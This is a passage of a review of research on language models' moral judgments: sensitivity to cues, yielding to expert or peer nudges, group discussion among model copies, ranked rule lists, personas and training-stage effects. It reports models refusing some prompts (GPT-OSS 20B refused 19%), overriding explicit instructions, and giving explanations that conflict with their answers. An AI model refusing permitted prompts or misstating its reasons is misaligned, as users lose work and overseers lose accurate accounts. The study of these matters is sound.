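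Blandfort and colleagues treat the denials as a mismatch between models' reports and their behavior. That is fair for the condition as a whole but less so for individual replies. In the hospital pilot, the model chose the bus-terminal patients 47% of the time without a cue and 88% of the time under the contrary cue, so it might have made about half of the latter choices without the cue. A denial could be correct in any one of those trials. The denials are still poor evidence that a cue had no effect, because a model receives only one version of the prompt and cannot compare its answer with the one it would otherwise have given.

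Reasoning made models less responsive to some cues and more responsive to others. On triage, it cut the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%, and on BBQ it left these effects unchanged or slightly weaker. The effect of the three worked examples more than tripled on both. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task, which may explain the increase. Reasoning also raised the default share of triage choices that saved the larger group from 82% to 97%.

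### Whether models yield more to good advice

Pressure sometimes points to the right answer, and a model should perhaps yield to it then. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested pressure toward both right and wrong answers on nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. They collected 972,000 answers to two-option questions that came with a note saying that experts or most respondents had chosen one of the options. Half the notes pointed to the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and half to the other.

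Kim and Flanigan compared how often a nudge corrected a wrong answer with how often it made a right one wrong. On factual questions, strong nudges corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and changed 31.8% of right answers to wrong ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Dividing the first rate by the second for each model and then averaging across models gives 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" about morality, meaning that they follow good and bad advice equally.

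The models' baseline accuracy undermines this conclusion. Before any nudge, they matched the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, sorting them into right and wrong splits them at random. Nudges will then overturn about the same share of each group, and the ratio will be near 1 even if the model has firm moral views of its own.

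Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguity by repeating the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed. The ratio for moral questions was 0.94. But their counts imply that even on these questions, only 51% of the answers matched the benchmark. If the models agreed this widely on moral grounds, their answers would probably match the labels more often than chance. A shared tendency to choose the same letter could produce this pattern, because the correct answer was A in exactly half of the questions.

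The experiment is more informative about how easily pressure overturns moral answers, whatever their quality. Strong misleading nudges overturned 10% of Llama 3.1 70B's initially correct answers and 68% of GPT-4o mini's. A system prompt telling models not to follow outside consensus without evidence cut the average share overturned from 37% to 16%, so developers can partly adjust this tendency. Asking models for a sentence or two of reasoning before they answered raised that share to 51%.

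That last result seems to conflict with the triage findings, where reasoning weakened the effect of social pressure, but the nudges were different. A claim that leading experts "definitively" endorse an answer looks like a premise a model can reason from, whereas a user's wish does not. On BBQ, too, reasoning strengthened the effect of survey claims and weak hearsay but not of user preferences. This explanation doesn't fully fit, because on triage reasoning weakened the effect of survey claims as well.

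### Discussion among copies of a model

Pressure can also come from other models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared six models working alone with groups of two or three copies of the same model. A model working alone wrote an argument and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable an action was. In a group, the copies were told to seek a consensus and discussed the case for six rounds, and then each gave a private rating.

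Discussion made the models more accepting of harm for the greater good in "personal" dilemmas, where someone must harm another person directly, as on the footbridge. It multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8, but did not significantly change ratings in "impersonal" dilemmas such as the lever case. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

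One published discussion is about a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first copy initially rated handing over a child at 2. Its later ratings were 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and its private rating was 7. No new facts came up during the discussion. The copies praised each other's points, repeated the phrase "moral resilience" and suggested several times that their scores were still too low.

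Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the change cannot come from averaging the views of different models. It could come from having a partner, from the instruction to agree, or from writing about the case at length. The main comparison is between a single reflection and six rounds of discussion, so it can't separate these explanations.

Human groups also become more utilitarian after discussion, and earlier research attributes this to closer attention to outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the causes are different in models and vary from one model to another. Their results for impartial beneficence are hard to interpret, because they report an overall rise in groups but no significant rise in any of the six individual models and a significant fall in three. The results for instrumental harm are clearer, with acceptance rising significantly in five of the six.

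### A profile in place of a score

Most of these shifts are too large and regular to be noise. Added benefits moved nearly every model towards breaking rules, and discussion raised ratings in personal dilemmas but not in impersonal ones. DeepSeek tended to follow cues, while GPT-5.2 tended to go against them. These resemble the if-then patterns that Mischel and Shoda described in people, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models improvise their moral answers from nothing.

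However, the effects of cues differed between benchmarks. On triage, cues tended to move models further towards the option they already favoured, while on BBQ, cues tended to move models away from it. Shifts against the cue were common on triage and almost absent from DailyDilemmas. A profile measured on one kind of question may therefore fail to predict a model's behaviour on another, and none of the four studies tried to predict a cue's effects on one benchmark from its effects on another. So far, the evidence supports stable profiles within a type of task but does not show whether a model has one moral profile across all types.

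One number would not be enough to describe a model's moral style, even if its profile were perfectly stable. GPT-5.2's 47% in the hospital case was accurate, but it described the model's behaviour only when nobody expressed a preference, and nobody could have used it to work out how the model would respond when someone did. Across the three question sets used by Blandfort and colleagues, the strength of a model's default preference accounted for about 16% of the variation in how unevenly it responded to opposing cues. A description of a model's moral style therefore needs at least three figures for each type of question, one without a cue and one with a cue in each direction. The extra measurements are affordable, since all the experiments in that study cost about $3,000.

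## Whether an instruction to follow an ethical theory overrides the default

A remark about a survey or a user's wishes can shift a model's verdict without specifying how to judge the case, whereas an explicit instruction to follow an ethical theory specifies which moral priorities to apply. The adjustable-setting view predicts that the model will follow those priorities in every case, while the trained-disposition view predicts that it will stop following them when they call for direct harm.

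### Four ranked lists

CORDA, a benchmark by Singh and colleagues, tests this with 90 dilemmas, fifteen in each of six groups: trolley cases, medical cases, scarce resources, animals, conflicts between people, and choices that set humans, animals and robots against one another. Each dilemma states the possible actions, their consequences and what happens if the model does nothing. Singh and colleagues gave the dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, both without moral guidance and with each of four ranked lists of rules.

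| List | Rules, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| Utility | Minimise harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots |
| Utility + Agent Harm | The same, but the agent's own survival comes before harm to robots |
| Dual-Process | Avoid directly harming humans, then minimise harm to humans; then the same two rules for animals, and then for robots |
| Dual-Process + Agent Harm | The same, but the agent's own survival comes just before minimising harm to robots |

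The prompt told the model to follow the list strictly and to treat the first rule as the absolute highest priority. It left out rules about beings that did not appear in the dilemma, so in an ordinary trolley case the Utility list had only one rule, to minimise harm to humans. None of the lists names an ethical theory. Under the Utility list, only the harm an action causes matters, as it might for a utilitarian, but few utilitarians would put the slightest harm to a human ahead of any amount of harm to animals.

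Singh and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt at the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and ten more at a setting that allows variation. They counted a refusal as a choice to do nothing. This rule mainly affects the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19.0% of prompts, while each of the other nine models refused less than 2.6%.

### Scoring a choice against a list

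The scoring formula comes from Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, who designed it for software agents moving around small grid worlds. Each rule receives a score M between 0 and 1 for how well the model's choices satisfy it. The total is a weighted average:

total = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The lowest rule has a weight of 1, and the other weights follow from the bottom up:

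wₖ = 1, and wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1)/β

β is the smallest difference in a rule's score that the researchers treat as meaningful. With these weights, an improvement of β on one rule outweighs all the rules below it combined.

Take the footbridge case and a list with two rules: avoid directly harming humans, then minimise deaths. Rosen and colleagues measure harm in such a case as deaths out of five. Pushing the man breaks the first rule and kills one person, so it scores 0 and 0.8. Leaving him alone keeps the first rule but lets five people die, so it scores 1 and 0. If β is 1, the lower rule has a weight of 1 and the upper rule a weight of (1 + 1)/1 = 2:

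push: (2 × 0 + 1 × 0.8)/3 = 0.27

do not push: (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3 = 0.67

Swapping the two rules would reverse the result, giving 0.53 for pushing and 0.33 for leaving the man alone. A smaller β makes the top rule more dominant. Rosen and colleagues give the example of β = 0.01, which produces weights of 200 and 1. The table adds the lever case, assuming that pulling a lever does not count as direct harm.

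| Action | Two rules, weights 2 and 1 | Two rules, weights 200 and 1 | Utility list (one rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge: push | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| Footbridge: do not push | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Lever: pull | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Lever: do not pull | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0 |

### Levers, lifeboats and surgeons

When the prompt contained no list, nine of the ten models made choices that scored highest on the Dual-Process list. Singh and colleagues call this a strong deontological default. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, made choices that scored highest on the Utility list.

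This count favours the Dual-Process list. Singh and colleagues warn against comparing scores across lists, because the lists contain different numbers and kinds of rules. In the table above, pulling the lever is the best action on both lists, but it earns at least 0.93 on the two-rule list and only 0.80 on the Utility list, because somebody dies whatever the model does. The same ceiling may partly explain why most models scored 0.87 to 0.99 when told to follow the Dual-Process list, but 0.72 to 0.93 when told to follow the Utility list. Singh and colleagues attribute that gap to the difficulty of comparing amounts of harm.

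The models' choices in individual cases are better evidence. All ten pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. On the footbridge, nine of the ten let the five people die in more than half of runs, even when the prompt contained a Utility list that required pushing. Compliance with that list also collapsed in two other cases, where saving five people required throwing a passenger off an overcrowded lifeboat or having a surgeon kill a healthy patient for the organs.

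Singh and colleagues also sorted every combination of model, dilemma and list by whether the model chose the best action. Depending on the model, the choice was right without the list in 24.2% to 27.7% of cases, wrong without it but right with it in 47.0% to 60.0%, and wrong both times in 14.0% to 27.4%. The lists corrected the largest share of initially wrong choices for Mistral Small 24B (81%) and the smallest for Cohere's Command-R 7B (63%).

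Average scores, however, rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 when the prompt included a list. Both results can hold because the shares count only whether the model's most likely action in each case is right, while the scores average ten varied runs and give partial credit. If a model goes from four correct runs out of ten on the footbridge case to six, its most likely action changes from wrong to right, but with weights of 2 and 1 its score rises by only 0.08. With weights of 200 and 1, a model that switches from leaving the lever alone to pulling it gains just 0.004, because both actions satisfy the top rule.

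Scores were also high without a list. The lowest average with a list was 0.841, so every model must have averaged at least about 0.79 without one. Wrong choices must have received most of the available credit, which left little room for improvement. The small rise in scores therefore doesn't show that the lists had little effect on what the models chose.

The default is right in only a quarter of cases, which is also hard to explain unless many dilemmas offer three or more actions. In a dilemma with two actions where the Utility and Dual-Process lists disagree, an unguided choice must be right according to one of them, so it should be right about half the time. Singh and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. The lever, footbridge, lifeboat and transplant results do not depend on this classification.

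### Harm avoidance or bad reasoning

Singh and colleagues argue that harm avoidance learned in safety training overrides the stated priorities, and the four sacrifice cases fit this view. Compliance falls as the killing becomes more direct, even though the instruction and the numbers of people killed and saved stay the same. But the cases also differ in other ways. The transplant case is a standard objection to utilitarianism, and people who write about it usually condemn the surgeon, so the models may have learned that verdict in pretraining rather than from safety training.

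The explanation fits the full set of uncorrectable cases less well. Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fire in a tall building, where Command-R had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. The list put human harm first and robot harm second. Command-R pushed the worker off a ledge, arguing that the robots could help to rescue people in future and that its choice therefore "prioritises human life over robot destruction". It failed to reason from the rule it had just repeated, and a stronger aversion to direct harm would have led it to the right answer, which was to leave the worker alone.

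The results by type of dilemma show that a strong default is not always hard to override. Without a list, models leaned most towards the Dual-Process ranking in the medical dilemmas and in those that mixed humans, animals and robots. With a list, the medical dilemmas had the largest share of uncorrectable cases (31.0%), but the mixed dilemmas had the largest share of corrected ones (68.3%).

Singh and colleagues report uncorrectable cases by model and by type of dilemma, but not by whether the list called for direct harm, so the range of 14.0% to 27.4% combines harm avoidance with plain mistakes. For these models, the evidence that a harm-avoiding default survives instruction comes from a few well-known cases. Singh and colleagues also used only one format for the lists, so they cannot show whether stating the same priorities differently would have led the nine models to push.

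### One split with two names

Singh and colleagues describe a deontological default, whereas Himmelreich describes a "utilitarian default" in OpenAI's models. The findings may differ because they tested different kinds of model. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that proprietary models tend towards utilitarian reasoning and open ones towards deontology. Himmelreich tested only proprietary models, while the CORDA models have open weights.

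But the verdicts in the two studies are mostly alike. When Himmelreich described the cases in full, his four models nearly always endorsed pulling the lever, much like the ten models in CORDA. Only one of his models, o3-mini, endorsed pushing in most of its answers, and at most one of CORDA's ten models pushed in most runs.

The two labels emphasise different halves of this pattern. Himmelreich was describing the models' uniform recommendation, under many wordings, to pull the lever. Singh and colleagues were summarising a benchmark in which the best outcome often requires hands-on harm. Both found models that accept a death caused by a lever and usually reject one caused by a push, and people's judgments differ in the same direction.

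The comparison is rough because CORDA's chart of these choices covers prompts that included the Utility list. Models that mostly refused to push with that list are unlikely to have pushed more without it, but some may have pulled the lever less often. The type of model could still matter, since OpenAI's o3-mini pushed more readily than nearly all the open models, but its training to reason before answering might explain that equally well.

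### Prompts that name a theory

CORDA gives models rules without naming a theory, whereas Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) named the theory in *Pull or Not to Pull?*. They told fourteen models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as an ethics expert guided by one of nine outlooks, or gave them no outlook. Each model had to answer Yes (pull the lever) or No to 27 trolley problems from a popular website, many of them absurd, and explain each choice. Ding and colleagues then checked by hand whether the explanations supported the answers.

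| Outlook in the prompt | Answered Yes | Explanation conflicted with answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Naming a moral outlook in the prompt clearly changed the models' verdicts. In a case about saving a best friend at the cost of five strangers, 81% of answers favoured the friend when the prompt named family loyalty, compared with 13% when it named fairness. All the models would sacrifice themselves to save five people when the prompt named no outlook or named utilitarianism, but only 29% would when it told them to obey the law.

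Telling the models to follow deontology lowered the share of Yes answers by only 3 points, but this is weak evidence that they ignored the instruction. In several of the problems, pulling the lever saves five people but destroys the Mona Lisa or the puller's life savings, and few deontologists would object to that. Many also accept pulling the lever in the original case, where the death is a side effect. Nobody has worked out what share of Yes answers a faithful deontologist would give.

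Explanations conflicted with answers most often under deontology, in 14% of cases, or about 53 of 378 answers. Ding and colleagues report that these explanations often cited a rule such as never harming innocent people, while the answers followed the consequences when the stakes were high. In these cases the models adopted the theory's language but gave the verdict they would probably have given anyway. CORDA's footbridge results may reflect the same persistence of the default, in the opposite direction. The default favours the better outcome when the choice involves a lever, which deontology has to overcome, but it favours restraint on the footbridge, which the Utility list has to overcome. However, Ding and colleagues collected only one answer for each combination of model, problem and outlook, and 8% of explanations conflicted with the answer even when the prompt named no outlook.

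Every problem in the study involves a lever or something like it. The study therefore shows that telling models to follow a named theory can change their verdicts in cases where they already tend to act, but it does not test whether the instruction can make them approve of pushing someone.

A model's stated reasons follow instructions more readily. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* tested three small open models with a neutral prompt and with prompts that named Kantian deontology or utilitarianism, with or without a definition. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory to the case. In all three models, naming a theory raised its own score and lowered its rival's, and the two changes totaled between 0.75 and 1 point. One of the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest average score in CORDA under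 instruction. A small model can thus argue like a Kantian or a utilitarian on request, but the scores measure only its reasons, not its verdicts.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about a larger model. The researchers built one version of GPT-4o on deontological principles and another on utilitarian ones, and report that each reliably kept to its theory in a validation study. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged each dilemma themselves. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act led to a better outcome, and in the other half a similar act did not, so the researchers could estimate participants' deontological and utilitarian leanings separately.

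People who talked to the utilitarian version became more utilitarian, and their deontological leaning did not change. The deontological version had the opposite effect. Both shifts were still present two weeks later. The same underlying model evidently gave advice that moved people towards different theories, even though GPT-4o without such principles almost never endorsed pushing in Himmelreich's tests. However, the utilitarian version could have shifted people's average judgments without recommending every sacrifice, so Lyu and colleagues do not establish what it does in the cases where CORDA's models stopped complying.

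### Hinting at a theory

A user may argue in the terms of an ethical theory without telling the model to adopt it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested such prompts in *Incoherent by Design?*. For each combination of four scenarios and three theories, they wrote three versions of a question that used the theory's vocabulary but never its name. They gave the questions to Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers to the same scenario under the same theory for contradictions.

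Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from one scenario under deontology, in which someone tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shops. Seven of the nine pairs in that scenario were contradictory. Across all the scenarios and theories, their tables imply 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

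Even these lower figures are doubtful. One version of the dementia question states that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth and asks whether lying is morally correct. Another states that telling the truth puts a rigid rule ahead of the duty to protect a vulnerable person and asks whether telling the truth is morally correct. Both use the language of duty, but the first is worded against lying and the second against telling the truth, so a model that answered them differently could be applying one theory correctly.

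Some of the contradictions are also hard to recognise. Llama's answer to the first question made the morality of the choice depend on motives and consequences, while its answer to the second made it depend on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as conflicting because one describes what the decision rests on and the other states an obligation, though most readers would think them similar. Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer per question, so they cannot tell contradictions from chance variation.

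The experiment shows that a model does not always follow a hint. Llama answered the duty-based questions by weighing compassion, distress and long-term effects, which is not deontological reasoning. Singh and colleagues explicitly instructed the same model to follow a theory, which is a fairer test of whether it can keep to one.

### Personas that move some models and not others

An instruction can only work on a model that responds to the content of the question. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open models a Norwegian questionnaire based on Haidt's theory, which scores each of five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) from 6 to 36. They compared the scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians and used two control questions to detect inattentive respondents.

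Three models failed the attention check. Their average scores still looked human, because flat answers near the middle of the scale resemble the average of many people's answers. Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B passed whether 1 meant the lowest rating or the highest. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing with the usual scale but about 30% with the scale reversed, which suggests that it was responding to the digits rather than their meaning.

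Andersen and Dichas then put personas in the prompt. One cared most about protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone fairly, and another cared most about loyalty, tradition and order. They added up the differences in the relevant scores between the two personas, for a maximum of 60 points. The total was 32.6 for Gemma, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. It was below 2 for two of the models that failed the check and about 11.5 for the third. The personas changed the attentive models' scores substantially and had little or no effect on two of the three others.

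A third persona described a typical Norwegian adult without giving any scores. It reduced the squared Mahalanobis distance between the models' profiles and the Norwegian average by 44% for Gemma, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B. This measure penalises a deviation less if Norwegians vary more in that direction. The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the reversed-scale check from about 30% to 98%, so it changed how the model read the questionnaire as well as what it answered.

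It is less clear that the models adopted a Norwegian outlook. Reversing the answer scale, with no persona, cut Gemma's distance from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Andersen and Dichas averaged the two scale directions for these models to reduce this effect. The persona was also described as having "moderate" moral views, which could have pulled extreme scores towards the middle, where most of the Norwegian averages lie.

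Their other intervention supports that suspicion. They took a pair of contrasting sentences about loyalty and betrayal, computed the difference between the internal activity each produced, and added it to the models' activity at one layer. In Gemma this raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Subtracting the difference should have lowered loyalty, but loyalty rose by 1.0 and the profile became flatter. It was then 1.87 from the Norwegian average, closer than the Norwegian persona had brought the model. In the two Qwen3 models, the edits nearly erased the differences between the five concerns. Andersen and Dichas built each edit from a single pair of sentences, applied every edit at the same layer, and chose the strength by testing only one of the six models, so the failure is weak evidence about better-designed edits.

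### The missing test on frontier models

None of these experiments gives a late-2026 frontier model an explicit ethical theory and a case where following that theory requires causing direct harm. The most capable models in *Pull or Not to Pull?* date from mid-2025, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models may behave differently from the ones they tested.

Research on newer models has described their defaults instead. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had five frontier models label the ethical theory behind their own answers. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, with or without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 used the deontology label most, for 41% to 45% of its answers. A model could label most of its answers utilitarian and still refuse to push the man off the bridge when told to minimise deaths, so these labels cannot replace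 a test with explicit instructions.

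## Which stage of training produces the pattern

A default that survives instructions probably comes from training. Singh and colleagues trace it to preference training, while Cheung and colleagues trace it to chat fine-tuning. Other researchers have looked for the source by comparing models before and after each stage, or by fine-tuning the same pretrained model in different ways. Their answers differ, partly because they measured different things.

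### Measuring reasons and choices separately

Samway and colleagues compared training stages using their 640 self-driving car dilemmas. The people at risk differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. The two groups are the same size in half of the dilemmas, and one group is larger in the other half.

One measure, the gap, compares the two kinds of reason in an answer. A second language model lists the reasons in order of relevance. The first reason counts as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/3, and so on:

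gap = (C − D)/(C + D + O)

C, D and O are the weighted totals of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons. If an answer appeals mainly to treating everyone equally, a deontological reason, and then to saving the most lives, a consequentialist one, its gap is (0.5 − 1)/1.5 = −0.33. A model's average gap can range from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

The other measure is how often the model saves the larger group in the 320 unequal dilemmas. A model that always picked the first option would score about 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, Samway and colleagues found that models with high scores also tended to make the same choice when the groups swapped places. A rise in this score can therefore come from less sensitivity to the order of the options rather than more weight on group size.

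When models reasoned before deciding instead of explaining afterwards, the average gap fell from 0.23 to 0.05 and the rate at which they saved the larger group rose from 64% to 79%. Samway and colleagues describe the reasons given before a decision as mostly deontological, but an average of 0.05 is close to an even split. Those reasons leaned towards deontology in dilemmas about gender (−0.14) and, slightly, social status (−0.04), but towards consequentialism in dilemmas about age (0.36), where models often mention the years of life each person has left.

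Among more capable models, reasons were more deontological when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist when they were not. These tendencies can cancel out, leaving an overall gap near zero.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models they could find.

| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Gap | Saved the larger group |
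|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, QwQ 32B | −0.09 to 0.18 | 77% to 93% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off and on | −0.04 to 0.13 | 92% to 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off and on | −0.23 to −0.01 | 95% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | −0.08 to 0.26 | 58% to 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | −0.12 to −0.09 | 74% to 99% |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 to 0.05 | 94% to 96% |

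On average, the gap rose by 0.16 and the saving rate by 13 percentage points. Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models better at trading off numbers.

The pairs are a weak test of that idea. Each Qwen 3 pair uses a single set of weights, with reasoning switched on by a line in the system prompt, yet the gap still rose by 0.17 and 0.22. The two distilled Llama models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on text from DeepSeek R1. In the remaining pairs, the gap rose by 0.27 for QwQ and fell by 0.05 for R1. Samway and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently. They asked the ordinary models to write out their reasoning before the decision, but asked the reasoning models only for a decision and classified the reasoning those models produced on their own.

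### Before and after preference optimisation

A few developers publish both the SFT and DPO versions of a model. This allows a closer comparison, because the later version starts from the earlier one's weights. The last row of the table covers twelve models that all started from Tülu 2 13B and differed in their preference data.

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
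| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 62% to 65% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 | 59% to 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 | 80% to 88% |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 50% to 62% |
| Tülu 2 13B, twelve datasets | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.41 | 57% to between 55% and 66% |

After DPO, Tülu 3 70B gave slightly more deontological reasons, but its choices saved more people. The same happened in both OLMo models. Taken at face value, these results suggest that DPO moved the models' reasons and choices in opposite directions, so a researcher who measured only the reasons would have misjudged how the choices changed.

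A less striking explanation is possible because the gap covers all 640 dilemmas, whereas the saving rate covers only the unequal ones. DPO could have made reasons more deontological in the equal dilemmas, where no choice saves more people, and more consequentialist in the unequal ones. Reasons and choices would then have moved together in the unequal dilemmas, the only ones where both were measured. The published checkpoint results can't be used to test this because they do not separate the two kinds of dilemma.

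The earlier version of the paper covered only the first four models, and Samway and colleagues took them to show that DPO generally makes larger models more deontological. After adding the twelve Tülu runs, they concluded that DPO does not push models towards any particular theory. That is fair for the whole set, but the Tülu runs were more consistent. The gap rose in eleven of the twelve, by 0.01 to 0.24, and fell only with the HelpSteer dataset.

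These runs also bear on the claim that training for harmlessness produces a deontological style. Training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which answers are more helpful and harmless, raised the gap by 0.09 and left the saving rate unchanged. Data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange raised the gap by 0.10, and a dataset of worked mathematics problems raised it by 0.06, so harmlessness data had much the same effect as data with little moral content. But somebody dies in the car dilemmas whatever the model chooses, so these dilemmas do not test the aversion to direct harm that Singh and colleagues had in mind.

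### Egalitarian reasons that save more people

All of these gaps depend on how Samway and colleagues sorted the sixteen reasons. They classify egalitarianism, or treating everyone as morally equal, as deontological, yet models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often. Only the reason "saving the most lives" correlated more strongly with how often models saved the larger group.

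Samway and colleagues take this to mean that models consider the equal value of every life as well as the number of lives. The two considerations are hard to separate, though, because a utilitarian relies on lives having equal value to conclude that five count for more than one. Someone who thinks a doctor's life is worth more than a criminal's could save one doctor over five criminals. Egalitarianism rules out that choice, so it supports the utilitarian answer in the cases that the saving rate measures.

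One sample answer shows the difficulty. A model choosing between two criminals and two women wrote that from "a utilitarian perspective" there was no reason to favour either group, and picked the first. The second model labelled the answer as egalitarian and as picking at random. Both labels count as deontological, so the answer receives a gap of −1 despite its explicitly utilitarian reasoning.

Samway and colleagues acknowledge that many reasons fit either theory and call their classification a heuristic. A different classification could change the results considerably. In the example above, where equality came first and saving lives second, counting equality as consequentialist would move the gap from −0.33 to 1. The small shift in Tülu 3 70B, from −0.07 to −0.12, may therefore reflect more mentions of equality rather than a turn towards rules and duties.

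### Biases that appear after fine-tuning

The dispute over whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more began with biases outside ethics. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, which had undergone SFT on examples of instructions and good responses. Some of the OpenAI versions had also undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback.

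One of the three biases tested was the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Each bias score is how often a model picks the option the bias favors when the question contains the bias's trigger, minus how often it picks that option when the trigger is absent, so 0 means no bias. On the certainty effect, the pretrained GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback 0.67. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.29 after. Most of the other scores rose too.

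A low score does not necessarily mean that a pretrained model lacks the bias, however. In another of the tests, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that answers this way shows no human bias because it is not responding to the content of the question. The researchers also gave pretrained models a few unrelated examples to show them the format. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. Mistral apparently had the bias before instruction tuning but did not show it when asked the question without examples. The researchers left open whether fine-tuning creates such biases or only brings them out.

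### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on the Tulu-2 instruction dataset, and T5-11B, which its developers had fine-tuned on Flan. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, three times per combination with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases in every version. Greater similarity between versions that shared a dataset would suggest that the instruction data produced the biases, while greater similarity between versions that shared a pretrained model would suggest that pretraining did.

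The versions grouped mainly by pretrained model. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when members of a group are close to one another and far from the other group. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Two groups found by a clustering algorithm also scored 0.104. The pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or a set of ChatGPT conversations.

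Pretraining thus explained more than the choice of instruction data did, but the groups were loose, with a silhouette score of only 0.104. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the starting model, not just the text it learned from. The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral reduces this problem because those two models are much more alike.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on most of the biases that the researchers used to select the models. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5 scored 0.17. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo versions still scored negative and most T5 versions positive. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, and the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues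 call what pretraining leaves behind a "latent bias", but they assume it in their causal model rather than observing it directly.

Study 4 by Cheung and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A chat version of Llama 3.1 showed omission and "no" biases that the pretrained version lacked. Chat fine-tuning made the difference, but it may have brought out something already present in the pretrained model. Testing this would require giving the same chat fine-tuning to a different pretrained model and checking whether the biases appeared again.

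### What instruction data and preference data each change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) attribute a larger role to fine-tuning. They started from four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured their stances repeatedly during training. The 550 questions covered eleven contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample.

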